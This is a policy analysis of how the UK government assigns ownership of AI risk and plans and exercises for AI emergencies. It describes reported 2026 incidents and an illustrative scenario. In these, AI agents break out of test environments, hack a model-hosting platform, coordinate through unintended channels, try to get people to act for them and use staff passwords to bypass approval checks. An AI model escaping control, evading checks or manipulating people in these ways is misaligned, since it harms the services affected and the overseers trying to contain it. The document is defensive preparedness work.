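The digital resilience entry already covers several sectors failing at once, so this gap is smaller than the others. The main difference is how the emergency might develop. In the global IT outage of July 2024, one faulty update caused many computers to fail within hours. An AI agent could instead affect hospitals on Monday and councils on Thursday, and its behaviour could change as engineers tried to stop it.

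A guest commentator for RUSI, a defence and security think tank, describes a related problem, "mass criticality", in which ordinary software can become critical infrastructure because many organisations depend on it and on one another. For example, the South Korean online retailer Coupang reportedly failed to cancel a former engineer's access fully, which exposed data from 33.7 million accounts, equivalent to about two-thirds of the country's population. The case did not involve AI, but it illustrates how much damage could follow if a company gave an AI agent too much access.

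Jarvis (2026), in *National Security*, told Parliament in March that policy makers are "encouraged to identify" linked and compound risks whenever they update the NSRA. This is weaker than the July rule on chronic risks, under which a department must show how AI affects its own risk. Departments are only encouraged to consider what happens if several of them face an AI problem together.

### Why a plan for one kind of AI could fail

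The Covid-19 pandemic provides the best defence of the common-consequences approach. The government had based its pandemic scenario on influenza, but a different disease arrived. It has since broadened its approach to cover all five routes by which diseases spread. A plan for one cause can fail when the real cause is slightly different, but a hospital that can handle a surge of patients is useful in either case.

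The same mistake would be easy to make with AI, because the technology changes so quickly. The government left AI agents out of its July 2025 assessment, only a year before the break-ins during tests. An AI emergency plan that relied on asking one developer to switch off its model would work if the model ran only on the developer's computers, but it would fail for an open-weight model running on somebody else's machines. Better paper procedures for hospitals would help in either case.

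The government could still build a capability specifically for AI. After Covid-19 it broadened its pandemic planning but kept it separate from generic plans for mass casualties, because responders to a pandemic have to stop the disease from spreading. A similarly broad capability for AI would let responders trace and isolate autonomous software regardless of who made it. Parts of this capability would also work against ordinary malware, which would make the cost easier to justify.

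Relying on generic plans also requires knowing who will use them. The National Audit Office's *The UK's resilience to severe space weather* (2026) found that the centre of government did not fully understand how different sectors would respond to severe space weather, including whether they would use generic plans or ones written for it. Such weather includes solar storms, which can disrupt power networks and satellites. The report also found that few sectors had tested their plans thoroughly, because simulation exercises had been limited.

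The government had listed space weather as a risk and made the science department responsible for co-ordinating the work. If officials don't know which plans sectors would use even for that risk, they should be cautious about assuming that generic plans will work for an AI emergency with no entry of its own in the risk register. The comparison is imperfect, since space weather has its own physical effects and warning systems.

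### What local forums assess and plan for

The government also assesses whether local resilience forums can respond. It began with a pilot in September 2024 that covered evacuation and shelter, community resilience and local co-ordination. In three further rounds during 2025 and 2026, the Cabinet Office and the housing department added these capabilities:

- Utilities and transport: gas and electricity, water, fuel, telecommunications and transport disruption
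- Health and hazards: excess deaths, animal disease and flooding
- Security: cyber, counter-terrorism, and chemical, biological and radiological incidents

The Cabinet Office says the results helped departments find gaps between national and local plans. Its progress report does not include scores for individual forums, so outsiders can't use it to tell which areas would cope best with a long digital outage.

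The choice of capabilities shows that the government already makes exceptions to its doctrine when a cause requires specialist work. Evacuation and telecommunications are needed in many emergencies, but other capabilities address particular causes, such as animal disease, terrorism and flooding. Cyber is the most relevant exception for AI, and officials could add questions about AI agents to the cyber assessment without creating a new category. They might ask whether a forum knows which councils and hospitals share a supplier, or how it would find out that a seemingly normal system was giving false information.

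Forums also publish community risk registers. The UK Government says in its guide that these consistently give high priority to flooding, interruptions to water supplies, outages, pandemics, terrorism and severe weather. It also lists examples of other priorities for each of the 38 English forums. None of these examples mentions AI, but some concern technology more broadly. They include cybersecurity for local services in Gloucestershire, "digital (cyber) resilience" in Nottingham and Nottinghamshire, and risks from increasing reliance on technology in Thames Valley.

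This is only weak evidence about the full registers, because the government chose a few examples for each area. AI could appear in a register under cyber attacks or misinformation. But the national register has no AI emergency for forums to adapt, so a forum that wanted to plan for one would probably have to write its own scenario.

Local planners may be able to prepare usefully without much detail about AI. A council can keep an offline list of residents who need urgent care and plan how to pay people if its computer systems are unreliable, even if it can't trace software in a Dublin data centre. It would still need national officials or the companies involved to warn it when a system that appeared to be working was no longer safe to use.

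## Who in government owns AI risk

The UK government's public list of lead departments does not name one for AI. Several bodies study AI, advise on it or could help in a crisis, and since July 2026 some of the most important have been in the Cabinet Office. The government has said more about who assesses AI than about who would have to stop an AI system that was causing an emergency.

### What a lead department has to do

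In the UK, a lead department must try to prevent the risks it owns, as well as assess and plan for them. It must also identify the other departments it needs and make sure everyone's role is clear. For AI, this would include finding out in advance which companies could trace an agent or shut it down.

The UK government sometimes makes one body responsible for assessing a risk and others responsible for responding to it. The Met Office, the national weather service, assesses severe space weather, but the transport department leads the response to its effects on aviation, and the energy department does so for the electricity network in Great Britain. The Met Office has to understand solar storms but doesn't need a plan for diverting aircraft, so this division is sensible as long as somebody has each job.

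### AI and the published list

The list dates from August 2023 and covers 46 types of emergency, from drought to disruption of the armed forces, but no AI emergency. The government left out a small number of risks for national security reasons, so AI could have a lead department that the public doesn't know about.

The government assigns responsibility for critical services mainly by what has stopped working, so the same department leads whether the cause is a cyber attack, a software failure or a supply problem. A department would therefore be responsible for many effects of an AI emergency, even though none is responsible for AI itself.

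| Effect of an AI emergency | Who leads the response in the 2023 list |
|---|---|
| Hospitals cannot provide normal care | The health department in England, devolved governments elsewhere |
| Banks cannot process payments | The Treasury |
| Electricity or gas supplies fail | The energy department in Great Britain |
| Phone and internet services fail | The science department, which the government has since broken up |
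| Somebody interferes with an election | The Cabinet Office and the housing department |
| Other government services fail | The Cabinet Office supports the response |
| An AI agent keeps copying itself from one sector to another | No entry |

In the model scenario, an AI agent corrupts the records of NHS trusts and councils. The health department would lead on hospitals in England, and the Cabinet Office would probably support the response in the councils. Both would be dealing with the damage, and the list gives neither the job of finding the agent's remaining copies.

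The government could reply that cyber attacks don't have their own entry either. Sector departments lead on the effects, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises on technical matters. AI could work the same way, which would avoid arguments about whether an attack that used AI was really an "AI emergency". But this model needs a specialist body that can help contain the incident, and in September 2026 the government was still planning that capability for AI agents.

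If an unlisted emergency has no clear lead department, the Cabinet Office advises the Prime Minister on which to choose and co-ordinates the response until there is a decision. This safeguard is useful, but it only operates once an emergency has begun. Most of the problem for a risk without an owner is that there is no similar default for earlier work, such as writing a plan, agreeing contacts with AI companies or holding an exercise.

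The classified National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA) could identify which department owns AI risk. Angela Eagle, then a Cabinet Office minister, told MPs in June 2026 that the NSRA "embeds clear accountability for lead Government Departments across all risks", according to Westminster Brief's *National Resilience Planning* (2026). That assurance applies to AI only if the NSRA contains an AI scenario, in which case some department should own that risk.

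The UK Government is also rewriting its guidance for lead departments, which will set minimum expectations for everything from identifying a risk to recovering from it. In July 2025 it promised to publish the guidance by the end of that year. Its *Progress report September 2026* (2026) gives a target of October to December 2026. Clearer duties would help departments that already own a risk, but would do little for AI unless the government also named an owner.

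### The science department's AI risk register

In its 2023 white paper, the government promised a central function to monitor AI risks. This was a sensible response to its decision to leave AI regulation to existing bodies, because a health regulator and a financial regulator might each see only part of a problem.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) later kept an AI risk register that seems to serve much of this purpose. In the February 2026 answer that disclosed the register's loss-of-control scenarios, Jarvis said it covered "the full spectrum of AI risks that could impact the UK", including risks to national security, defence, the economy and society. Jarvis did not say whether the central function had compiled the register, and gave no individual entries, scores or owners. The public therefore can't tell from this answer how serious officials think each risk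 is or what anyone has to do about it.

Jarvis also didn't explain how the register relates to the NSRA. The AI register is broader in that it covers effects on society and the economy that the government would normally class as chronic risks. But an NSRA entry requires more of officials, because a lead department has to score the scenario and plan for it.

DSIT may have used its AI register to choose AI scenarios to propose for the NSRA, in which case a lead department should be planning for any that the government accepted. But if loss of control stayed only in the AI register, perhaps nobody had to prepare a response. The published evidence is consistent with either possibility.

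#### Where the register sits now

In July 2026 the new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, broke up DSIT and split its main functions between three departments, as set out in the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). The Cabinet Office took over AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector and the AI Security Institute (AISI). Science and innovation went to the business department, now the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Telecoms, online safety and the Government Digital Service went to the culture department, which became the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport.

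The Cabinet Office did not mention the AI risk register in this summary. The register most likely belongs to the Cabinet Office, because the people who set AI strategy and study AI risks now work there. However, Ball (2026) reported in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* that the business department would oversee AI adoption and preparedness as well as frontier technologies, and that the culture department would get the government's AI incubator. Ball warned that Burnham might have spread AI policy "so thinly that no one is able to grasp it".

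In August, Dame Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, said ministers had not confirmed where DSIT's teams were going, according to Civil Service World's *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup* (2026). Three senior ministers wrote to the committee about the reorganisation on 8 September.

The culture department was one of four bodies that issued the Cabinet Office's October 2026 press release on AI risks, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). It was probably included because much of the release is about cyber defences and the department is now responsible for cyber security policy, according to SC Media UK's *How The UK's Recent Cabinet Changes Could Impact Cybersecurity*. Its involvement does not necessarily mean that it had taken over the register.

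The break-up also made the list of lead departments out of date. The August 2023 version lists DSIT as the lead department for telecoms. Officials can work out the new lead department from where telecoms policy has moved, but they should not have to do so during an emergency.

### How the government divides the work

Several bodies would probably take part in an AI emergency. The last column of this table is inferred from their published roles.

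| Body | Main role | What it could contribute in an AI emergency |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | Tests advanced AI systems and works with developers on safety | Knowledge of how the system behaves, and contacts at AI companies |
| National Cyber Security Centre | Advises on cyber threats and on using AI agents securely | Advice on protecting networks and removing an agent from them |
| COBR Directorate | Co-ordinates emergency planning and crisis management in the Cabinet Office | A structure for decisions and for bringing departments together |
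| Prime Minister's AI Taskforce | Drives overall AI strategy | Access to the Prime Minister and knowledge of AI policy |
| Cabinet committee on AI | Brings ministers together on AI | Authority to settle disagreements between departments |

AISI's position resembles the Met Office's on space weather. It is probably the best-informed body on the hazard itself, but it doesn't run hospitals or power networks and has no general authority over the companies it studies. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) emphasises that AISI is not a regulator and relies on voluntary co-operation. A developer could withhold a model or an incident report, and AISI might have no power to require it.

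Another reason to separate assessment from response is that one of the 2026 incidents happened during AISI's own testing. In *Artificial intelligence update*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), told Parliament that AISI had stopped all relevant activity, investigated what went wrong and published the results. That was a responsible reaction to a near miss, but after a more serious incident the public would probably want somebody other than AISI to lead the investigation.

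The COBR Directorate, by contrast, can bring people together for almost any emergency, but it would need specialists to tell it whether shutting down an AI agent was safe or even possible. The Cabinet Office formed it in 2025 by merging the teams responsible for long-term resilience and short-term crisis management. Jarvis (2026), in *Emergencies*, said the merger would put every phase of crisis management under a single director.

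The taskforce and the Cabinet committee are closer to the Prime Minister, but neither is an obvious body to plan for emergencies. The Cabinet Office says the taskforce will drive strategy and "unlock the opportunities" of AI for growth and public services. By October its work also included resilience to AI risks. PoliticsHome's *Andy Burnham Warns AI Could Grow Faster Than We Can Control It* (2026) reported that he gave this warning on 30 November. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, November 2026) announced that Burnham would chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

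A committee chaired by the Prime Minister could be very useful for deciding which department owns each AI risk. It could, for example, make one department responsible for planning for loss of control and require the others to co-operate. But ministers would still need officials to write the plan, and would need to agree how the committee fits with the National Security Council's existing sub-committee on resilience, since an AI emergency could reasonably go to either.

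It is also unclear which minister would be responsible. Narayan attends Cabinet without being a full member and, according to BCS's *All change in government departments for the tech sector*, has a role in both the Cabinet Office and the business department. Ball questioned how much of the government's AI work Narayan would oversee from day to day. By September Narayan was giving Parliament the government's account of the AI incidents and answering a committee's questions about regulation, so the government had a clear ministerial spokesperson on AI. But the lead department model also requires an accountable Secretary of State, and the government hasn't said publicly who that would be for an AI emergency.

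#### The case for making the Cabinet Office the owner

The department responsible for a policy usually also owns the related risk. Under that rule, AI risk has belonged with the Cabinet Office since July 2026, as it is now responsible for AI strategy, AISI and the COBR Directorate. The Cabinet Office could combine technical knowledge with experience of managing crises, and it has more influence over other departments than DSIT had.

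One concern is that the same department would promote AI and prepare for its failures. Officials who want hospitals to adopt AI quickly might be reluctant to plan for a day when hospitals have to disconnect it. This conflict is real but not unusual. The Treasury, for example, makes financial services policy and also leads the response when those services fail.

A bigger problem may be that the Cabinet Office normally co-ordinates and challenges the departments that own risks, so if it owned AI risk, somebody else would have to check whether its plans were good enough. The independent panels that the government has promised for whole-system emergencies could do this, but only if AI counted as such an emergency.

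### The Covid-19 Inquiry's criticism

The idea that the Cabinet Office should own more risks predates the reorganisation. In its first report, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry called on the government to abolish the lead department model for emergencies that affect the whole of society (Markson, 2025, *Crisis response handbook update sets out more prominent role for Cabinet Office*). It wanted the Cabinet Office to lead on them instead.

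A department leading on a risk that crosses sectors may lack authority as well as expertise. In a pandemic, a health department can plan for patients, but it can't decide how schools, prisons and the border will cope, or make an equally senior department improve a weak plan. AI raises the same difficulty because one system could be used in many sectors, and no sector department would have a full view of it.

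The government rejected abolition and made the Cabinet Office a co-leader on whole-system risks instead. In its update on the Inquiry, the UK Government described what this involves:

- The Cabinet Office has written an internal operational plan for each catastrophic risk, with indicative thresholds for taking over the response.
- It jointly chairs the boards that oversee a number of these risks and review the plans of individual sectors.
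- The boards can take unresolved problems to ministers on the resilience sub-committee.

The government cited the expertise of lead departments and the risk of confusion if the Cabinet Office duplicated their work. For example, companies might not know whom to call. Roger Hargreaves of the Cabinet Office told the National Resilience Committee (2026) that the old model had "worked really well" but needed an adjustment after Covid.

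Not everyone thought the adjustment was enough. The committee's chair, Baroness Coussins, said witnesses had described the system as "response and recovery-heavy but planning and preparedness-light". The fire chiefs' lead on resilience had suggested a national lead agency and thought the fire and rescue service could take on that role. Eagle, by then security minister, replied that the Cabinet Office already had the expertise the government needed, and advised the committee not to "get too hung up on structures".

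The government's defence is strong for the effects of an AI emergency, since the health department does know more about hospitals than a new agency would. It is weaker for the cause, because no sector department has a similar relationship with the companies that build the most advanced AI systems. AISI, which is now in the Cabinet Office, has that relationship. The government's reasoning therefore supports having the Cabinet Office lead on the AI system while other departments deal with the damage.

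The post-Covid improvements also depend on how a risk is classified. Officials write operational plans and set up boards for risks they have already judged catastrophic, so AI would not automatically get either if they have assessed it only as chronic.

### Which powers an owner could use

An owner would also need legal authority to act. In January 2026 the government received a parliamentary question about what it could do to delay or prohibit the release of an AI model that AISI thought could seriously help people make weapons of mass destruction. Narayan replied that the government prefers to regulate AI where people use it, and pointed to laws in particular sectors, but did not name a power to stop a release. The Procurement Act 2023, for example, can keep risky suppliers out of public contracts, and other laws protect against chemical and biological incidents.

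Under these laws, a department could still refuse to buy a system it thought unsafe, which could reduce the number of hospitals that might later have to disconnect it. But excluding a supplier from future contracts does not stop an agent that is already running.

In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in the UK's arrangements for AI safety, including the lack of powers to restrict or halt deployment and of mandatory incident reporting. The committee also warned that most of the leading developers are American or Chinese and outside the UK's jurisdiction. A new power might therefore be easier to enforce against a British data centre or customer than against the company that built the model.

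#### Emergency regulations

The strongest existing power is in Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which allows ministers to make temporary regulations that can do anything an Act of Parliament could. In principle, ministers could use these regulations to order a British data centre to disconnect a customer, or a company to hand over technical information.

The UK Government treats these powers as a last resort. The action must be urgent, necessary and proportionate, and existing laws must be inadequate. The emergency must also meet the Act's tests of serious damage to human welfare, the environment or security. Regulations lapse after seven days unless both Houses of Parliament approve them, and ministers must renew them after 30 days if they are still needed.

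The disruption to health care in the model scenario would probably meet the Act's human welfare test. It would be harder to justify regulations against an AI system that had copied itself widely but had not yet hurt anyone. The Act covers emergencies that are about to happen, so ministers would not have to wait for deaths, but they would need to show that serious damage was imminent. They also couldn't rely on the security test unless somebody was using the system for war or terrorism. The difficulty is that the system would probably be easiest to stop early on, when the evidence of danger was weakest.

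The time needed to make regulations is another difficulty. The lead department has to confirm that no other power would work, get its minister's agreement, chair a working group of officials, draft the regulations and ask COBR to agree the wording. Government lawyers review the text, and ministers normally consult any devolved governments it affects. The Cabinet Office expects that a major incident involving AI agents could develop faster and spread more widely than the incidents governments are used to.

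A designated owner could save much of that time by drafting regulations in advance. It could work out what orders the government might need to give, and to whom, and check which existing laws were sufficient. The Cabinet Office could lead the drafting for an unlisted risk, but it would start during the emergency. The current review of the Act could also consider whether AI needs a narrower power, with its own safeguards, that officials could use sooner.

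#### What the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill may add

The government was still taking the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill forward in October 2026. Narayan told Parliament that the bill would require organisations behind critical services, such as health, energy and transport, to identify and manage cyber threats, including those that use AI. The government was also considering whether to cover autonomous systems more fully in a statutory code of practice or in the NCSC's technical guidance.

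In October the Cabinet Office went further and said the government would explore strengthening the Bill and the wider rules to cover loss of control. The government would also look at how organisations could identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. It planned to work out the details with parliamentarians, technical experts and the organisations that would have to follow the rules.

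Incident reporting would fill a clear gap, because the owner of AI risk can't revise a scenario or warn hospitals about a near miss that nobody reports. In July, several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In a letter to Narayan, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), Onwurah asked which reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether they were adequate.

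Duties on essential services may be less effective at preventing a loss of control. Narayan said that the organisations affected by the summer's incidents had all met the cyber security standards in their jurisdictions, and that better controls and monitoring by those running the AI agents would "almost certainly" have prevented the incidents. If so, a law that made hospitals improve their defences would limit the damage but not address the main failure. The government would also need to impose duties on the people who test and operate the agents, some of whom are abroad.

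Neither Narayan's statement nor the October release describes a power to make a developer switch off a model. Narayan told MPs in September that the government was keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration, and said in October that it would "legislate wherever necessary". Until Parliament passes a more specific law, the owner of an AI emergency would probably have to rely first on companies' co-operation, and on emergency regulations if that failed.

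## Response plans and exercises for AI emergencies

The UK government has a detailed public guide to running a national crisis, but its planning for emergencies caused by AI agents seems to be at an early stage. In October 2026 it announced work on how to respond to such emergencies. By early December there was no sign of a published plan or a UK exercise on AI, though the government may have an unpublished plan or have run an exercise privately.

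### What a usable plan contains

A good response plan lets people who have never worked together act quickly on poor information. They need to know when to activate the plan, who is in charge, whom to call at night, which decisions they can make without asking, what to tell the public and how to tell when the emergency is over.

*Planning for Significant Cyber Incidents* (Kotila, Hodgson and colleagues, 2022), published by the American research organisation RAND, sets out five steps for writing a response plan for cyber attacks: gather data and survey the threats, set objectives, develop courses of action, draft the plan, and evaluate the risks to it. The last step would matter a lot for AI, because a plan might depend on a developer that doesn't respond, or on an email system that the AI agent can read. After these steps, officials have to distribute the plan, train people to use it, test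 it and keep it up to date.

In the UK, the Amber Book and related guidance cover much of the general part of a response plan. The last column of this table lists what planners would probably have to add for AI.

| Part of the plan | What general guidance supplies | What AI would need |
|---|---|---|
| Triggers | Thresholds for a local, departmental or COBR response | Warning signs that come before serious harm, such as an agent copying itself outside its operator's systems |
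| Roles | A lead minister, a senior official in charge and a lead department | Somebody to direct the search for the agent across many organisations |
| Contacts | Links between departments, devolved governments and local responders | Night-time numbers for AI developers, cloud providers and large IT suppliers |
| Decisions prepared in advance | Standard objectives and a list of national capabilities | Rules on when to disconnect a system, who can order it and which services must stay on |
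| Public messages | A shared way of working for government press officers | Advice for people whose records may be wrong, and a way to prove that a message is genuine |
| Recovery | A process for closing COBR and handing over to longer-term structures | Tests for remaining copies and for damaged records |

The standard objectives of crisis response can conflict in an AI emergency. The UK government's *Little Amber Book* (2025), a summary of the main guide, lists them as protecting life, keeping everyday activities going, upholding the rule of law and protecting UK interests overseas. Disconnecting a hospital's records system might protect patients from wrong information but delay their treatment. Doctors and officials could work out in advance which departments can cope without the system and for how long.

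Public messages could also be harder to write than usual. Government Communications' *Crisis communications operating model* emphasises an authoritative voice, because harmful misinformation can get in the way of the response. But officials may not know for several days which records are correct. They would need to admit this and still give people something useful to do, such as bringing their medicines to an appointment.

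### The Amber Book at the speed of an AI agent

The UK Government's Amber Book gives guiding thresholds for activating COBR, including effects that cascade across several sectors and a crisis that exceeds the lead department's capacity to co-ordinate. The model scenario of corrupted hospital and council records would probably meet both on its first day. There is no presumption in favour of activating COBR, but the Amber Book advises officials who are in doubt that it is generally better to activate it and stand it down later.

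That advice suits AI because early evidence is likely to be ambiguous. *Managing Response to Significant Cyber Incidents* (Hodgson, Clark-Ginsberg and colleagues, 2022) points out that a major cyber incident is hard to tell from a routine one in its early stages. A few missing test results could come from an ordinary software fault, which a hospital has no reason to report to the Cabinet Office.

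The Amber Book also distinguishes "rising tide" crises, which take days, weeks or months to develop, from "rapid onset" ones. A loss of control could be either, depending on whether the agent spreads quietly before doing any damage. A third category may fit best: the "rolling crisis", which stabilises and then flares up again, sometimes because nobody has dealt with the root cause. The government's example is a series of strikes. In an AI emergency, officials might close COBR once hospitals were working normally, then have to reopen it because engineers had missed a copy of the agent.

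#### The daily timetable

From the second day of a crisis, COBR follows an indicative daily timetable. Its secretariat meets first, and departments send in information an hour later. The secretariat issues a shared situation report two hours into the timetable, and senior officials meet at three hours. Departments send more information at five hours, and a second report goes out at six. Ministers meet at seven hours, when the latest information from departments is about two hours old.

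A seven-hour gap between the secretariat's meeting and the ministers' meeting is quick for a flood but could be slow for software. Suppose an AI agent has reached three organisations when the secretariat meets, and the number doubles every two hours. It would have reached about 34 by the time ministers meet. The doubling time is invented, and real spread would slow as the agent ran out of accessible systems, but a report that was accurate when departments wrote it could still be badly wrong by the time ministers read it.

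The timetable isn't fixed, and COBR can work around the clock at first. But more frequent meetings would solve only part of the problem, since departments also need time to find out what is happening. It would probably help more to let specialists take limited steps on their own, such as closing an account or isolating one network. Ministers could then focus on decisions that might cause a second emergency, such as asking a cloud provider to shut down a whole region.

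Automated defences could also save time. *UK Government Rolls Out Agentic AI Defense Plan Alongside Industry Pledge* (SecurityWeek, 2026) reports that the director of GCHQ, the intelligence agency that includes the NCSC, said in May that the agency had drawn up a blueprint for using AI agents in "machine speed cyber defense". Such a system might isolate a rogue agent in seconds, but it might also disconnect a hospital by mistake. Planners would therefore have to decide which actions it could take without human approval.

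#### Getting reliable information and advice

COBR's situation team is supposed to challenge reports that don't match planning assumptions. This check is useful in a flood, because officials have a fair idea of how many homes should have lost power. If the government has no planning assumptions for a runaway AI agent, the team will have little to compare the reports with. The affected organisations' figures may also come from systems that the agent has altered.

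The government can convene the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), best known from the Covid-19 pandemic, for scientific advice. The Government Chief Scientific Adviser can also call a precautionary SAGE before a crisis reaches COBR. This happened in 2024, when bird flu spread among livestock in the United States. The experts discussed the uncertainties, the level of risk to the UK and what should prompt further action.

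A serious AI incident abroad would be a good reason to do the same. AISI and outside researchers could advise on whether the same failure was likely in the UK, and NHS suppliers could check whether they used the same model. Officials would need a list of AI experts who could join at short notice and had no financial interest in the company concerned.

### The work announced in October 2026

On 12 October 2026 the Cabinet Office announced that it was working with the NCSC and AISI on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. It conceded that a major incident would require new expertise and capabilities because of its possible speed and spread.

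This is strong evidence that officials considered the existing arrangements insufficient at that date. They were still looking at how to respond, which suggests they had no finished plan, though they could have had a draft or temporary arrangements.

Narayan told Parliament in September that the government had committed £115 million to two programmes, one on AI and biosecurity and the other to build a capability for responding to incidents involving AI agents. Narayan did not say how much each programme would receive or when the capability would be ready. The funds come from the Defence Investment Plan, and the UK government's *Defence Investment Plan oral statement* lists them alongside £100 million for a defence AI taskforce.

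The incidents of summer 2026 give some idea of what the new capability would have to handle. Narayan said that one agent had used a previously unknown software flaw to break out of an isolated test environment. In another case, hundreds of agents co-ordinated over several days through channels nobody intended them to have. Some agents also tried to get people to do things for them. Responders therefore couldn't assume that an isolated system would stay isolated, that stopping one agent would stop the others, or that a message asking staff to reconnect a computer came from a colleague.

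A response plan also needs a way for the government to find out about an incident quickly. Woollacott (2026), in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, reported Narayan's warning that a major cyber attack similar to a recent one on Australian healthcare was "likely, if not inevitable" in the UK. In the Australian case, the prime minister complained that OpenAI had taken far too long to reveal that its agents had breached the systems of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. If a UK plan started only when a developer told the government, a similar delay could mean missing the period when the agent was easiest to contain. The government is looking at how companies could report near misses, but hospitals and IT suppliers also need a way to raise the alarm.

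It would be normal for the government not to publish a plan even if officials had finished one. When asked in a parliamentary question in July 2025 whether the government would publish its plans for catastrophic risks, Abena Oppong-Asare, answering for the Cabinet Office, pointed to the Amber Book. Secrecy makes sense for details that could help an attacker. But much of an AI plan would depend on developers, cloud providers and NHS trusts, which can't carry out their parts without seeing them. The government could share those parts in confidence.

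### RAND's proposals for a loss of control

The most detailed public proposals predate the 2026 incidents. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) divides preparation for a loss of control into detection, escalation and containment.

Somani and colleagues found no agreement about which capabilities could lead to a loss of control or which warning signs would be best. Governments rely heavily on developers to test and monitor their own models, with limited outside checking. Models may also behave differently in tests, and people can modify an open-source model without anyone monitoring them. The researchers therefore want governments and developers to agree on a definition and criteria for detection, improve their tests and share more information, including about who is using large amounts of computing power.

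They found that companies' safety frameworks were inconsistent on escalation and that nobody had set clear thresholds for starting an emergency response. They recommend that developers write escalation protocols and hold regular training exercises. They also argue that governments should consider mandatory incident reporting and should protect employees who raise concerns.

They consider ordinary cyber security tools essential for containment but possibly insufficient, particularly if a system has gained control of significant resources before anyone notices. They recommend fast, flexible containment measures, more research, and better protection for the files that make up a model, so that nobody can steal them and run the model elsewhere.

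The missing thresholds are probably the easiest gap for the UK to fill. The following levels are only an illustration.

| Level | What has happened | First action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An agent exceeds its permissions, but its operator stops it within the operator's own systems | The operator reports the near miss within a day |
| 2 | An agent enters somebody else's systems or copies itself beyond its operator's control | The operator calls the NCSC within an hour |
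| 3 | An agent disrupts an essential service or keeps running after attempts to stop it | The Cabinet Office considers whether to advise activating COBR |

Several of the 2026 test incidents would have reached level 2, although none caused a national emergency. Early warning justifies some false alarms, but if the NCSC received hundreds of such calls a year, it would have to raise the threshold or employ more people to assess them.

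Developers' policies could help with level 1. Many leading companies have frontier safety policies, under which they test a model for dangerous capabilities and apply stricter safeguards as it passes each threshold. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) compares these policies with China's framework for emergencies and finds that they closely match the stages before an emergency. The policies are less useful once an emergency has begun, because test results can help a company decide how to protect a model, but responders need thresholds based on what a running agent has done.

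One objection to planning in detail now is that experts disagree so much about how a loss of control would unfold. But CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, sees similar uncertainty in the United States as a reason for a nimble approach that makes policymakers more aware of the risks and able to respond quickly. Much of RAND's advice fits this approach, since reporting channels, contact lists and exercises would be useful whichever scenario occurred.

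### What the government and others have rehearsed

The UK has a National Exercising Programme, and the government's *Exercising Best Practice Guidance* is a practical manual for the people who run its exercises. After the pandemic exercise PEGASUS, the next announced national exercise is on home defence, in 2027.

According to the Cabinet Office, the 2027 exercise will involve everyone from local responders to ministers, including hundreds of officials from crisis, defence and resilience teams. It is part of the Home Defence Programme, which co-ordinates military and civilian planning for international hostilities affecting the UK. Under the programme, the government is also updating its War Books, the traditional name for the central protocols on how departments would respond to conflict and threats against the UK mainland.

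Neither the exercise nor the War Books mention AI in their published scope. Both could still cover it, for instance through a scenario in which a hostile state uses AI to attack power networks. This would test whether departments could communicate during a long outage and decide which services to restore first. It would be a poor test of loss of control over AI, because participants would be looking for a human enemy.

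The organisers could change this by telling players halfway through that what they took for a foreign attack came from a British supplier's AI agent. Mistaking the source could be dangerous in a real conflict. The Cabinet Office warns that today's threats increase the risk of escalation and that the potential for miscalculation could be high.

The published scope of the independent panels on whole-system emergencies doesn't mention AI either. The panels will examine plans and recommend improvements, and the Cabinet Office will use the lessons from its pilot to plan for other whole-system risks in the classified assessment. Even without an AI scenario, a panel could ask whether the plan for a national power outage would still work if an AI agent kept interfering with the repairs.

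The government could practise for an AI emergency without waiting for a national exercise. The Amber Book describes a team that can run exercises at short notice on emerging risks likely to require COBR. The Cabinet Office has also trained more than 4,500 civil servants in crisis management since 2023, including over 155 of the most senior. Adding an AI scenario to that training would cost little and would reach many of the people likely to manage a real emergency.

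#### AI exercises elsewhere

RAND has run a series of exercises specifically about AI, called Day After AGI. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) Participants play the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, where the most senior national security officials meet, and recommend a government response to a development in frontier AI. Each scenario includes an acute crisis for national or economic security. The format is good for finding out which options senior officials lack and what they disagree about, but it can't show whether a hospital could disconnect a system safely or whether a supplier could find every copy of an agent.

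Senior leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were also practising for a backlash from the public and Washington after a catastrophic AI event, according to Raw Story's *AI brass war-gaming political revolt after a ‘catastrophic’ event insiders call inevitable* (2026), which summarised *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, October 2026). The event they had in mind was most likely a cyber attack that would knock out services such as banking or the internet.

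This suggests that people close to the technology take such an emergency seriously. But preparing for angry voters and politicians is different from preparing to help a government contain an AI agent. A joint exercise would be more useful to the UK, partly because it would show what a company's lawyers would let its engineers share in the first few hours.

### A tabletop exercise, hour by hour

In a tabletop exercise, participants discuss what they would do as a facilitator gives them new information. This illustrative example covers the first day of the model scenario, with the same IT supplier, 50 NHS trusts and 60 councils. The participants come from the Cabinet Office, the health and housing departments, the NCSC, AISI, two NHS trusts, a council, the IT supplier, a cloud provider and the AI developer. The exercise would take about four hours. At the start, only the facilitator knows that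 the agent has copied itself.

| Time | What the players learn | Decision they should face | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 07:00 | Two hospitals tell the supplier that test results are missing | Whether to report the problem outside the hospital | Each hospital assumes the fault is its own |
| 08:00 | Six more trusts report problems, and some results are attached to the wrong patients | Whether to stop using a system that still appears to work | Doctors keep using it because nobody has authority to stop them |
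| 09:00 | The supplier finds that its agent has used staff passwords to bypass approval checks | Who calls the NCSC and the AI developer | An argument over whether this is a cyber attack delays the calls |
| 10:00 | Councils report payment errors | Whether to activate COBR | Two departments run separate responses and compete for the same specialists |
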